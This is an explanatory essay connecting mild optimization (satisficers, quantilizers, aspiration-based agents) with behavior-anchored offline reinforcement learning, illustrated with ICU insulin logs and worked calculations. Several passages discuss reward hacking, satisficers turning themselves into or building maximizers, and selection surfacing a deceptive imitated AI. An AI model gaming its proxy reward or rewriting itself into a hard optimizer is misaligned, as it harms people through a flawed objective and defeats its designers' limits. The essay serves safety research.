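# Behavior-anchored offline reinforcement learning as a test of mild optimization

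## What are mild optimization and behavior-anchored offline reinforcement learning?

Mild optimization is a proposal from AI safety research that an AI system should pursue its objective to a limited degree instead of as hard as it can. Its proponents worry that people rarely manage to write down exactly what they want, and that a powerful system could do great harm by pushing a slightly wrong objective to its extreme. Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns how to act from a fixed log of past behavior, without trying out actions itself. Most of its algorithms are behavior-anchored, meaning they keep the learned behavior close to the behavior that produced the log.

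Both fields therefore keep an optimizer near some reference behavior, mild optimization because the objective may be wrong and offline reinforcement learning because data are missing. Mild optimization has remained mostly theoretical, while engineers have built offline algorithms and tested them on robots, games and medical records, so it is natural to ask whether we can learn anything about mild optimization from that experience.

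### A log of insulin doses

Hospital records are a useful example for introducing the terms of reinforcement learning. In *Insulin4RL*, Frost and Harris (2026) assembled 376,310 insulin decisions from the records of 12,209 intensive-care patients at one American institution. Each time staff measured a patient's blood glucose, they had to leave the insulin infusion unchanged, stop it, or change its rate.

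The *state* is the information used to make a decision. Here it is a sequence of up to 400 entries, with the patient's age, sex and weight followed by the past week's laboratory results and drug doses. The *action* is what the decision-maker does in that state. Frost and Harris let their models choose among sixteen actions: do nothing, stop the infusion, or change its rate by one of fourteen amounts, from a decrease of 5 units per hour to an increase of 5. A *policy*, written π(a|s), assigns a probability to each action a in each state s. The *reward* is a number that scores each step, here based on the next glucose reading. Under Frost and Harris's formula, the reward is highest for a reading near 112 milligrams per deciliter, positive between roughly 77 and 165, and negative outside that range.

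Insulin acts over hours, so the next reading alone is a poor guide to whether a dose was right. The *return* adds up all the later rewards, and a *discount* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the distant ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.95, a reward ten decisions away counts for about 60% as much as an immediate one. Clinicians do not measure glucose at regular intervals, so Frost and Harris also trained versions that discount by elapsed time, with a factor of 0.999 per minute. In those versions, a reward four hours away counts for about 79% as much as an immediate one.

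The *Q-value* of an action, Q(s, a), is the return one can expect from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. It obeys a recursion, in which s′ is the next state and a′ the action that the policy picks there:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

Many algorithms learn by adjusting their estimates to satisfy this equation. An algorithm with accurate Q-values for the best policy would only need to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

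### Learning from the log alone

Ordinary reinforcement learning gets its Q-values by trial and error, which is hard to justify on patients. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, Guy and McConville, 2022) compared a trial-and-error method with three offline methods on 30 virtual patients in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. The trial-and-error method drove glucose below 10 or above 1,000 milligrams per deciliter in 13.3% of test runs, while the offline methods never did. The comparison slightly disadvantages trial and error, because it used the last version produced in training, whereas earlier work with similar methods had kept the best one. But a hospital could hardly search for the best version on its patients either.

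An offline algorithm receives a fixed set of records, each holding a state, an action, a reward and the next state. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem, the algorithm must learn the best policy it can from these records, and it interacts with the real environment only after training has ended. Whatever generated the records is called the *behavior policy*. For the insulin log, this is a mixture of all the clinicians whose choices the hospital recorded, good and bad.

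The *support* of the behavior policy in a given state is the set of actions it takes with nonzero probability. In practice, researchers often use a small threshold instead of zero, as *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does. Frost and Harris removed every rate change above 5.5 units per hour from their labeled decisions, so a jump of 8 units is outside the support of the remaining data, which contain no evidence about what such a jump would do.

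*Behavior cloning*, the simplest way to use a log, trains a model to predict the logged action from the state, without using reward. Frost and Harris trained a clone whose predicted dose changes differed from the clinicians' by 0.61 units per hour on average. But a clone also copies the clinicians' mistakes, and *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that clones often cannot do better than the behavior policy.

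To do better than the logged behavior, a policy has to depart from it somewhere. The algorithm then has to estimate what would have happened had the doctor chosen differently, which Levine and colleagues call a counterfactual query. The estimate becomes less reliable the further the choice lies from anything in the records, and an algorithm that picks the highest Q-value will tend to pick actions whose values it has overestimated (extrapolation error). An *anchor* is meant to limit this problem. It consists of a reference behavior and a rule that keeps the new policy near it.

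Frost and Harris trained two standard offline algorithms on their log, and both resulting policies had higher estimated returns than the clinicians. No patient received a dose from these policies. Frost and Harris estimated the returns from the same kind of records used for training, and they point out that their estimation method is itself open to extrapolation error.

### When the reward is wrong

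The reward often represents what people want only roughly. Emerson and colleagues used the negative of a clinical risk score, so their agent received a negative reward at every step of a simulation. The simulation ended if the virtual patient's glucose left the survivable range, so an agent could reduce its total losses by letting that happen early. To prevent this, they added a penalty of 100,000 for that outcome, several orders of magnitude larger than anything the risk score could produce.

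An agent trains on the *proxy reward*, but its designers want to maximize the *true reward*. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) study another insulin simulator where the two differ by design. The true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin. They call the result *reward hacking* only when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy it started from.

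The same simulator shows why one should look at more than single actions. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference at every step looks almost identical to it, action by action. Over days, though, the small differences add up, and glucose settles far outside the healthy range. The *occupancy measure* picks this up. It is the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits over time, with later visits discounted:

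μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × expected sum over t of γᵗ · [1 if the policy is in state s and takes action a at time t, otherwise 0]

The factor 1 − γ makes the numbers sum to one. The return scaled by the same factor is the average reward under this distribution. Two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return for any reward function, so closeness in occupancy is a stronger condition than closeness in actions.

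### Measuring the distance from an anchor

An anchor needs some measure of how far a policy has moved. The basic quantity is the *density ratio*, P(x)/Q(x): how many times likelier the new policy P makes an action x than the anchor Q does. Two common measures average this ratio in different ways. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* takes its logarithm first:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)]

The *chi-squared divergence* uses the ratio as it stands:

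χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) [P(x)/Q(x) − 1]

Suppose a state allows only two actions, keeping the infusion steady and raising it sharply. The anchor raises it 1% of the time and the new policy raises it half the time. The density ratio is 50 for raising it and about 0.505 for keeping it steady. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is 0.5 × log 50 + 0.5 × log 0.505 ≈ 1.61, and the chi-squared divergence is 0.5 × 49 + 0.5 × (−0.495) ≈ 24.3. The second row below repeats the calculation for an anchor that almost never raises the dose.

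| Anchor's probability of raising | New policy's probability | Density ratio | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 50 | 1.61 | 24.3 |
| 0.01% | 50% | 5,000 | 3.91 | 2,499 |

Raising the dose is now a hundred times rarer under the anchor. Chi-squared grows about a hundredfold as a result, while KL little more than doubles. If the anchor never raised the dose, both would be infinite. Both measures mainly penalize a policy for often doing what the anchor rarely does. They penalize omissions much less, and a policy that always keeps the infusion steady is only 0.01 away from the first anchor on either scale.

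Many systems subtract such a distance from the reward during training. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives the usual objective as expected reward − β × KL(policy‖anchor), where a larger β keeps the policy closer to the anchor.

### Mild optimization

The term "mild optimization" comes from Arbital's *Mild optimization*, a page by the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It begins with a request to a very capable AI system to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, rather than filling the galaxies with pink cars or continuing to work for tiny improvements in its score. Yudkowsky distinguishes this from having low impact. A system could try as hard as possible to minimize its side effects, and that search might well find a flaw in how its designers measured them. The hope is that a mild optimizer would be less likely to find and exploit flaws in the rest of its design.

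Yudkowsky argues that bounding a system's utility does not limit how much effort it puts into maximizing that utility. Suppose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that further pink cars add nothing. The system can never assign success a probability of exactly 1, and it ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of a pink car above a plan with a 0.999 chance. There may always be some further use of energy or matter that makes success slightly more likely. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars raises the probability that at least one car is pink, then doing so maximizes expected utility.

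A better attempt is *satisficing*, a term from the economist Herbert Simon. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) summarizes it as behavior that aims at an aspiration level rather than an optimum. A satisficing AI might accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. This permits mild plans, but it also permits extreme ones with an expected utility of 0.99999999. One acceptable plan may be to build a maximizer and have it carry out the task.

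Stuart Armstrong made this point in the 2011 post *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. A maximizer of some utility will on average get at least as much of it as a satisficer. If the satisficer's own plan is complicated and rewriting its code is simple, becoming a maximizer is the easier way to reach its target. A commenter gave a numerical example. Sally is a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, and she enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so her expectation before the toss is 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten, which would raise her expectation to nine and meet her target.

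Other commenters objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change, and that one could write the cutoff into the utility function, so that anything beyond nine adds no value. The second suggestion describes a maximizer with a bounded utility, so the pink car example applies to it. The first objection seems right, though limited. Armstrong's general argument shows that a satisficer has no reason to *refuse* to become a maximizer. This is a weaker claim than the post's title, but it is still a problem for anyone who relies on satisficing for safety.

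Satisficers lack *reflective stability*. Yudkowsky's short entry of that name defines an agent as reflectively stable in some regard if, given the choice of how to build a successor or modify its own code, it will only build one that thinks similarly in that regard. A paperclip maximizer is reflectively stable in its goal of making paperclips. A satisficer will approve of another satisficer, but it may equally approve of a maximizer. Yudkowsky saw some progress in the *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the best fraction of a trusted distribution of actions, because it is not just as willing to rewrite itself into a maximizer.

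### From one field to the other

The *imitation-anchored agent* is probably the nearest thing to a mild optimizer in wide use. It optimizes an objective while a penalty keeps it close to an imitation of people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) described all the leading language models of the time this way, because developers first train a model to predict text, then apply reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for moving away from the predictor. As in the two-action example, if trusted people would almost never do some terrible thing and the imitation is faithful, a policy that often does it incurs a large penalty. But the agent gives up the best policies along with the worst.

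Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that satisficers and quantilizers would lose too much performance to be worth using as a safety measure. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have measured what anchored policies gain and lose on many tasks, and have found many ways in which anchors fail. Both fields also address the same danger, which is that an optimizer will select options whose scores are mistakenly high.

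Laidlaw and colleagues call the resemblance between their work on reward hacking and offline reinforcement learning superficial, because their work deals with misspecified rewards and offline reinforcement learning deals with a lack of coverage in the data. They left the question of whether offline algorithms would prevent reward hacking to future work. Better data coverage can correct a false estimate of how a dose affects glucose, but it cannot by itself correct a reward that puts low insulin costs above health.

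On the Arbital page, Yudkowsky treats reflective stability as the key difficulty in mild optimization. "Construct a second AGI that does hard optimization" must not count as a mild solution, however little effort it takes. He thought this problem was hard to exhibit in current machine learning algorithms or to represent faithfully in a toy problem, and concluded that "unbounded analysis", the theoretical study of agents with unlimited computing power, was likely to be the main way forward. None of the sixteen actions in the insulin log builds another optimizer, so the log can't be used to show whether an anchored agent would refrain from building one. Experiments of this kind can still provide evidence on less exotic parts of the proposal, such as how much an anchor reduces performance and whether it limits the damage from a bad objective.

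## What do proposals for mild optimization promise?

A system that pursues an objective only to a limited degree needs some measure of how hard it is optimizing. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) gave a few ad hoc examples of limited optimization. Game designers limit how far ahead a computer opponent searches so that people can enjoy playing against it, and engineers often stop training a model early to keep it from fitting its data too closely. But they saw no general way to penalize a system for optimizing too hard, because it was not yet clear how to measure optimization.

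The quantilizer avoids this problem by limiting how far the system's choices depart from a trusted distribution of actions, which is easier to measure. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a workshop paper, *Quantilizers* (2016), while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. The quantilizer's main attraction is a theorem about how much harm it can do when its objective is wrong.

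### How a quantilizer chooses

A *q-quantilizer* starts from a *base distribution* D, ranks the actions by its objective U, and picks at random from the best fraction q. Within that fraction it keeps the relative probabilities of D. Its probability P(a) of taking action a is therefore:

- D(a)/q if a ranks above the cutoff
- whatever probability remains, if a is the action at the cutoff
- 0 if a ranks below the cutoff

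MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. Suppose an AI system is asked to reduce cancer rates and could do so by spreading another fatal disease. A maximizer may choose this if its objective covers only cancer. A quantilizer will rarely choose it, provided that people would hardly ever do it.

Suppose an intensive-care patient has high blood glucose, and a faulty proxy reward always scores a larger increase in insulin higher. The base distribution below is invented and represents the choices of the clinicians on duty.

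| Change in insulin (units per hour) | Base distribution | 0.1-quantilizer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| +1 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| +2 | 15% | 50% | 0% |
| +4 | 4% | 40% | 0% |
| +5 | 1% | 10% | 100% |

The two largest increases become ten times as likely as under the base distribution, and the increase of 2 units gets the remaining half of the probability. With q = 1, the agent would imitate the clinicians. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions that the clinicians sometimes take.

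### The guarantee

Let c(a) be the *hidden cost* of an action, the amount by which the proxy reward overstates its true reward, and assume for now that it is never negative. By construction P(a) is at most D(a)/q for every action. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

So the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If q = 0.1 and the base distribution's expected cost is 0.01, the limit is 0.1. The insulin example reaches this limit if the increase of 5 units has a cost of 1 and the other actions have none. The clinicians then have an expected cost of 0.01, the quantilizer 0.1 and the maximizer 1. If only leaving the dose unchanged had a cost, the quantilizer would avoid it.

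This works even if nobody knows which actions are harmful, as long as actions drawn from the base distribution rarely do much harm. But the guarantee weakens quickly as q shrinks. With q = 0.01, the limit in this example rises to 1, which is no guarantee if harm is measured as the probability of a disaster, since a probability can never exceed 1.

The choice of q is therefore a trade-off. Writing k for the base distribution's expected cost, the quantilizer's expected true reward is at least the average proxy reward in the best fraction q, minus k/q. If the proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best fraction averages 1 − q/2, so the guaranteed true reward is:

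1 − q/2 − k/q

With k = 0.01, the guarantee is 0.49 for pure imitation, 0.85 for q = 0.1, and slightly less than zero for q = 0.01. The best choice is q = √(2k), or about 0.14, which guarantees 0.86. Once k reaches 0.5, imitation has the best guarantee. The numbers differ for other score distributions, but as q shrinks, k/q usually grows much faster than the average score. If scores are normally distributed, going from the top 10% to the top 1% raises the average score by only 0.9 standard deviations, while the limit on hidden cost rises tenfold.

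### Why the choice must be random

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the most expected proxy reward possible when the agent's expected hidden cost must never exceed 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the costs turn out to be. To guarantee this, no action can be more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, because the agent would exceed the limit if that action were the only costly one. Under this cap, an agent gets the most proxy reward by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows until the total reaches 1, as a quantilizer does.

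One can also read the theorem as a game against an adversary. The agent commits to a strategy, and the adversary then assigns hidden costs to the actions, keeping the base distribution's expected cost at or below k. The adversary does best by putting the whole cost on the action with the highest density ratio, which makes the agent lose k times that ratio. A maximizer that always takes an action with a base probability of 0.01% has a density ratio of 10,000, so with k = 0.01 it loses 100. If the action's base probability is zero, the loss has no limit.

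A quantilizer samples from, say, the top tenth of actions rather than always taking the one at the 95th percentile, because an adversary could put all the harm on that one action. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) points out that the same problem affects algorithms that pick a single action by maximizing a weighted sum of reward and similarity to demonstrations. When actions vary continuously, any single action has a base probability of zero, so the performance of these algorithms has no lower limit.

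The adversary that sets the hidden costs is a modeling assumption. It represents the designers' ignorance and an optimizer's tendency to select whatever its objective overrates. Designers who know more about the errors in their objective may do better with another rule. For example, if they know that the proxy becomes much less reliable near the top of the ranking, it can be best to discard the very highest-scoring actions too.

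### When the unstated part of the reward can be good

So far the hidden part of the reward could only be bad. Carey relaxes this assumption in the *robust reward problem*. The agent knows an explicit reward U and a distribution D of human demonstrations. True performance is U + I, where the *implicit reward* I is unknown. The demonstrations are *k-adequate* if the expected implicit reward under D is at least −k. The idea is that a teacher may leave something out of the stated reward, as long as the demonstrations reflect it. Carey shows that the strategy with the best guaranteed performance depends on the range of I.

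Suppose first that I can never exceed some number c. Then c − I is never negative, so it can play the part of the hidden cost, with an average of at most k + c under the demonstrations. Applying the earlier inequality to it gives:

expected implicit reward of the quantilizer ≥ −k/q − c(1 − q)/q

Setting c = 0 recovers Taylor's result. Carey shows that for a suitable q, no other strategy has a better guarantee. But even modest hidden benefits weaken the guarantee a lot, because they can offset hidden harms in the average. With q = 0.1 and k = 0.01, raising c from 0 to 0.1 increases the possible loss from 0.1 to 1. If clinicians do unrecorded good with one dose and unrecorded harm with another, their demonstrations may look harmless on average, and a quantilizer may keep the harmful dose while dropping the good one.

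Now suppose that I has a lower limit of −c but no upper limit. A maximizer is guaranteed the highest explicit reward minus c, and an imitator is guaranteed the average explicit reward minus k. Carey proves that no strategy can guarantee more than the better of these two. For the same evenly spread scores, with k = 0.01 and c = 0.3, the maximizer is guaranteed 0.7, a 0.1-quantilizer 0.65 and the imitator 0.49. If c = 0.8, the guarantees are 0.2, 0.15 and 0.49. The quantilizer does worse because it never takes low-ranked actions. An adversary can give one of those actions a huge hidden benefit and set I to −c for everything the quantilizer does, and the demonstrations will still be k-adequate.

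If the values of I have no upper or lower limit, only exact imitation has any guarantee. In the insulin example, the adversary could make increasing the dose by 5 units enormously harmful and leaving it unchanged enormously beneficial, so that the two effects cancel out at the rates the clinicians choose them. The quantilizer takes the harmful action ten times as often as the clinicians do and never takes the beneficial one, so its loss can be arbitrarily large.

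Which of these cases is realistic probably depends on the task. It seems reasonable to assume that an insulin dose has limited hidden benefits, but it is harder to assume this of a system that acts freely in the world for years, since even ordinary actions may have very large consequences that nobody foresees. MIRI acknowledged that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

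The guarantee can also hold when I is unbounded, if we assume more about the proxy. If the absolute value of the proxy's error averages at most k under the base distribution, hidden benefits cannot cancel hidden harms, and the quantilizer's average error is at most k/q. This requirement is stronger than k-adequacy because the proxy must rarely be far off in either direction.

### Many small choices

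Taylor's theorem covers a single choice, and MIRI lists repeated games as another setting where ordinary quantilizers do badly. If an agent quantilizes each of n choices separately, some sequences can become (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as under the base distribution. Frost and Harris's insulin records contain about 31 decisions per patient, so even with q = 0.5, quantilizing each dose separately could make some courses of treatment about two billion times as likely.

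Limiting each choice separately is enough if the choices are independent and their costs add up, because the total expected cost then stays within 1/q times the base distribution's. The limit can fail when the cost depends on the combination of choices. In a thought experiment from the early discussion of quantilizers, a trading system buys or sells one share each minute, and the base distribution gives each option a probability of 50%. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million minutes, runs the file as a program. No trade can be more than twice as likely as under the base distribution, so a limit on each trade would allow the system to write the code of a dangerous AI.

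Quantilizing over whole policies would restore the guarantee. But the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, and SatisfIA, a research project on non-maximizing AI agents, notes that a naive search over them soon becomes intractable.

### Is a quantilizer just a weak optimizer?

Some critics argue that a quantilizer is about as powerful as a perfect optimizer limited to log₂(1/q) bits of output. Suppose the base distribution consists of random strings of bits, each encoding a strategy. Any strategy that takes n bits to describe makes up roughly one in 2ⁿ of them, so a quantilizer with q = 1/2ⁿ must do about as well as the best n-bit strategy. Conversely, an optimizer could pick a strategy by giving its position in a fixed pseudorandom list. The first few multiples of 2ⁿ entries would almost certainly include a strategy from the top 1/2ⁿ, and its position would take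 little more than n bits to write down. These critics conclude that quantilizers fail too, because safety researchers had already considered restricting what an AI system can output and were not satisfied with it.

The equivalence seems right for random strategies, but nobody would want to use those as a base. A coffee-making robot with random motor commands would twitch on the floor, and q would have to be astronomically small before it made any coffee. If people steer the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 adds only two bits of selection to their behavior. It can be better than they are at making coffee, while its expected harm is at most four times theirs. We can learn little about safety from the comparison with a short-output optimizer unless we also specify the base distribution.

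Adam Jermyn makes a related point in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. A natural way to build a quantilizer is to train a generative model on human actions, draw about 1/q samples and return the best. A typical good person is unlikely to take over the world or to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry, and selection can make either more likely. Heavy selection may also reach samples in which the model imitates something other than a person, such as a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant biologist. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. Quantilizing also takes a lot of computation, since a thousand samples provide only about ten bits of selection, and a larger model might be a better use of the same computing power.

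A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other ways of getting the same power, and need not be safer than the generative model. The argument that danger must match power also has a gap. The factor 1/q is a worst case, and actual harm rises that much only if harmful actions are concentrated among those with the highest scores. Whether they are depends on the objective, so the question is partly empirical.

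According to the same discussion, the guarantee disappears if the hidden harm from an action has no upper limit. Strictly speaking, the guarantee requires only that the average harm over the base distribution be small, even if single actions can be arbitrarily harmful, but that average is hard to know in practice. After 1,000 harmless demonstrations, one can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of such actions are harmful, and a 0.01-quantilizer could raise a rate of 0.3% to 30%.

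### When good outcomes are rare

The inequality that limits harm also limits success. If the base distribution succeeds at a task with probability p, a quantilizer succeeds with probability at most p/q. For example, if people would find a cure for some disease in one attempt out of a million, a 0.01-quantilizer would find it in at most one out of 10,000. Arbital raises the related concern that a quantilizer's policies would tend to fall short of good long-run outcomes if those outcomes are very improbable given the status quo.

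The main problem with quantilizers, according to Taylor and colleagues, is that it is difficult to find a base distribution that is safe to sample from at random and whose top 1% will probably solve the task. The problem may be manageable for modest improvements on what people already do, but it is worst for the achievements people most want from very capable systems.

One suggested remedy is to feed the system's outputs back into the generative model, so that what counts as ordinary good work under the model improves over time. Jermyn thought this gradual improvement might be better than asking for superhuman work directly, but did not find it very comforting, since a continuous path could lead from an average person to a dangerous system. Each round also produces a new base distribution, and the evidence that the original one was safe does not automatically apply to it.

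### Building one

LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training systems that would prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100. In the comments, a co-author wrote that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

For moderate values of q, sampling approximates a quantilizer well. Drawing N actions from the base distribution and keeping the best makes no action more than N times as likely as it was under that distribution, so this method has the same guarantee as a quantilizer, with N in place of 1/q. It is slightly less efficient, since the best of ten draws ranks on average at the 91st percentile, while a 0.1-quantilizer averages the 95th.

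Sampling becomes impractical when useful actions are very rare. One proposed alternative trains two systems against each other, where one chooses actions and the other bets on whether a given action came from the first system or the base distribution. Another option is to rank recorded demonstrations by the proxy reward and train a model to imitate the top-ranked fraction, as Carey did in three simulated games with mixed results. This model only approximates a quantilizer, and Carey warns that it may do worse than the theorem guarantees.

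The base distribution also needs some variety. If people almost always do the same thing in a given situation, an accurate imitation of them leaves the quantilizer with almost nothing to choose from.

### Would a quantilizer stay one?

A satisficer may turn itself into a maximizer, and researchers disagree about whether quantilizers are better in this respect. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if such delegation is very unlikely under its base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of their environment, objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents.

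These claims are compatible. If an action drawn from the base distribution builds a maximizer with probability p, the quantilizer builds one with probability at most p/q. The protection comes entirely from how rarely trusted people build maximizers, since the agent has no preference for remaining mild. It would be weaker if the base distribution were drawn from AI researchers, whose work includes building optimizers.

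### Aiming for a target without an anchor

Some researchers want to avoid maximization without relying on a base distribution. The agents in the SatisfIA project have an *aspiration*, such as making the expected total of some quantity equal a given value. An agent that aims for exactly four apples would reject a plan that yields a million, whereas a satisficer could accept it.

If the agent's model of the world is correct, it can meet such a target if and only if the target lies between the lowest and highest expected totals that any policy achieves. The proof is simple, since the agent can toss a suitably weighted coin to choose between the minimizing and maximizing policies. This would be a terrible design, because an agent tasked with restoring the Earth's preindustrial temperature might randomize between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

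SatisfIA's algorithm instead randomizes at each step between two intermediate actions, one expected to fall short of the target and one expected to overshoot it, then passes an adjusted target to the next step. For example, if a market sells apples in packs of three, an agent that wants four on average can buy one pack with probability 2/3 and two packs with probability 1/3. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once.

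Many policies usually meet the same target, so the designers hope to select safer ones, for example by preferring those that change the environment less. But without a trusted distribution there is no equivalent of the 1/q limit on hidden costs, so safety depends on how good these additional criteria are.

### Claims that experiments could test

Taylor and colleagues suggested building games similar to the Atari classics, with glitches that a clever sequence of actions could exploit, and looking for methods that score well without using the glitches. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* identifies the intuition behind such limits, which is that finding a way to hack the reward takes more optimization than finding the desired behavior. Together with the theorems, this suggests several predictions about anchored policies:

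1. When the objective is wrong, the anchor should limit the harm. The policy may do worse than the base distribution, but only by an amount that depends on how far the anchor lets it move.
2. When the objective is roughly right, the policy should do noticeably better than imitation. Otherwise one might as well imitate, which has a guarantee in all of Carey's cases.
3. When the objective is useful but flawed, the best anchor should lie between the extremes, with true reward first rising and then falling as the anchor loosens. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that this pattern is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among a language model's outputs, including the best of N samples.
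4. The results should depend heavily on the base distribution. The same algorithm should do more harm if its data contain more harmful behavior, and it should struggle to find solutions that its data almost never contain.

Reflective stability is not on this list, since logs like the insulin records cannot test it.

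## How do offline algorithms keep a policy close to its data?

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning began anchoring policies to the data because ordinary Q-learning, which works well when an agent can try things out, fails badly on a fixed log. Some methods restrict which actions a policy may take or how often it may take them, and others lower the estimated value of unfamiliar actions.

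### Why Q-learning fails on a fixed log

Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy by repeatedly moving each Q-value toward a target:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

This update is called a *Bellman backup*. The maximum covers every possible next action a′, including actions that nobody took in s′. A neural network has to estimate the values of those actions by extrapolating from the actions in its training data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the resulting mistakes *extrapolation error*.

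The mistakes can lead to overestimation even if they average zero. If ten actions are equally good and the estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 too high on average. An agent that can act will soon try the overrated action, get a lower return than estimated, and correct the estimate. An offline algorithm can't try the action, so the error remains and each backup passes it on to earlier states.

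Suppose an insulin patient stays in the same state, the clinicians always leave the infusion unchanged, and every step earns a reward of 1. With γ = 0.95, the true value of leaving the infusion unchanged is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. Suppose the network starts with this correct value, but its estimate for some untried dose is always 2 points higher than its estimate for leaving the infusion unchanged. The first backup gives 1 + 0.95 × 22 = 21.9, and the second gives 1 + 0.95 × 23.9 ≈ 23.7. The last column below shows the results if the estimate for the untried dose is always 10% higher instead.

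| Backups | Estimate if the untried dose looks 2 points better | Estimate if it looks 10% better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| 10 | 35.2 | 43.3 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 359 |
| 100 | 57.8 | 3,423 |

With the constant error, the estimate levels off at 58, almost three times the true value. With the proportional error, it grows without limit because each backup multiplies the old estimate by 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045.

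Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem with DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains one network to choose actions (the *actor*) and another to estimate Q-values (the *critic*). They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and gave a DDPG agent three kinds of data:

- everything that another DDPG agent had experienced over a million steps, with a lot of random noise added to its actions for variety
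- the experience of another DDPG agent that was still learning, with both agents training on the same records at the same time
- a million steps from an agent that had already learned the task

In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The second case is the most surprising because the two agents used the same algorithm and data, and differed only in that one had chosen the actions. In the third case, the offline agent saw only expert behavior but quickly learned to take other actions, whose values it had overestimated.

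More data of the same kind may not help. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained another standard algorithm on expert data from a simulated running robot. Its Q-values became enormous while its actual returns were negative, and larger datasets did not fix this. The problem also occurs with discrete actions. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), standard algorithms did worse than the behavior policy on Atari games, where an agent chooses from a short list of joystick moves.

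### Imitating the best of the log

The simplest remedy is to avoid estimating the value of untried actions at all. Many offline algorithms maximize some version of this objective:

average over logged pairs (s, a) of w(s, a) × log π(a|s)

If every weight w is 1, this is behavior cloning. *Filtered behavior cloning* sets the weight to 1 for the trajectories with the highest returns and to 0 for the rest. The filter can also apply to single actions. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm called BAIL, which learns a value function and imitates only the actions that look good under it.

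Filtering whole trajectories can discard good decisions. If one patient had excellent treatment on the first day and poor treatment on the second, and another had the reverse, a filter may reject both records. A better policy would combine the two good days, which researchers call *stitching*. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, found that methods without repeated value backups did very poorly on tasks that require stitching. Filtering by return can also keep bad decisions, because a patient may recover by luck despite poor treatment.

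### Sampling likely actions and taking the best

Fujimoto and colleagues' own solution is *batch-constrained deep Q-learning* (BCQ). It trains a generative model to produce actions like those in the log. In a given state, the policy then does the following:

1. It draws n candidate actions from the model.
2. It adjusts each candidate by at most Φ, using a small network trained to increase the Q-value.
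3. It takes the adjusted candidate with the highest Q-value.

The Bellman backup uses the same procedure, so it maximizes only over these candidates. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, the policy imitates the logged behavior, and as n and Φ grow, it approaches ordinary Q-learning. Without the adjustment, this way of choosing an action is best-of-N sampling, which approximates a quantilizer.

BCQ also trains two Q-networks and gives more weight to the lower estimate when it computes the target. The estimates tend to differ in unfamiliar states, so this weighting discourages actions that lead to them.

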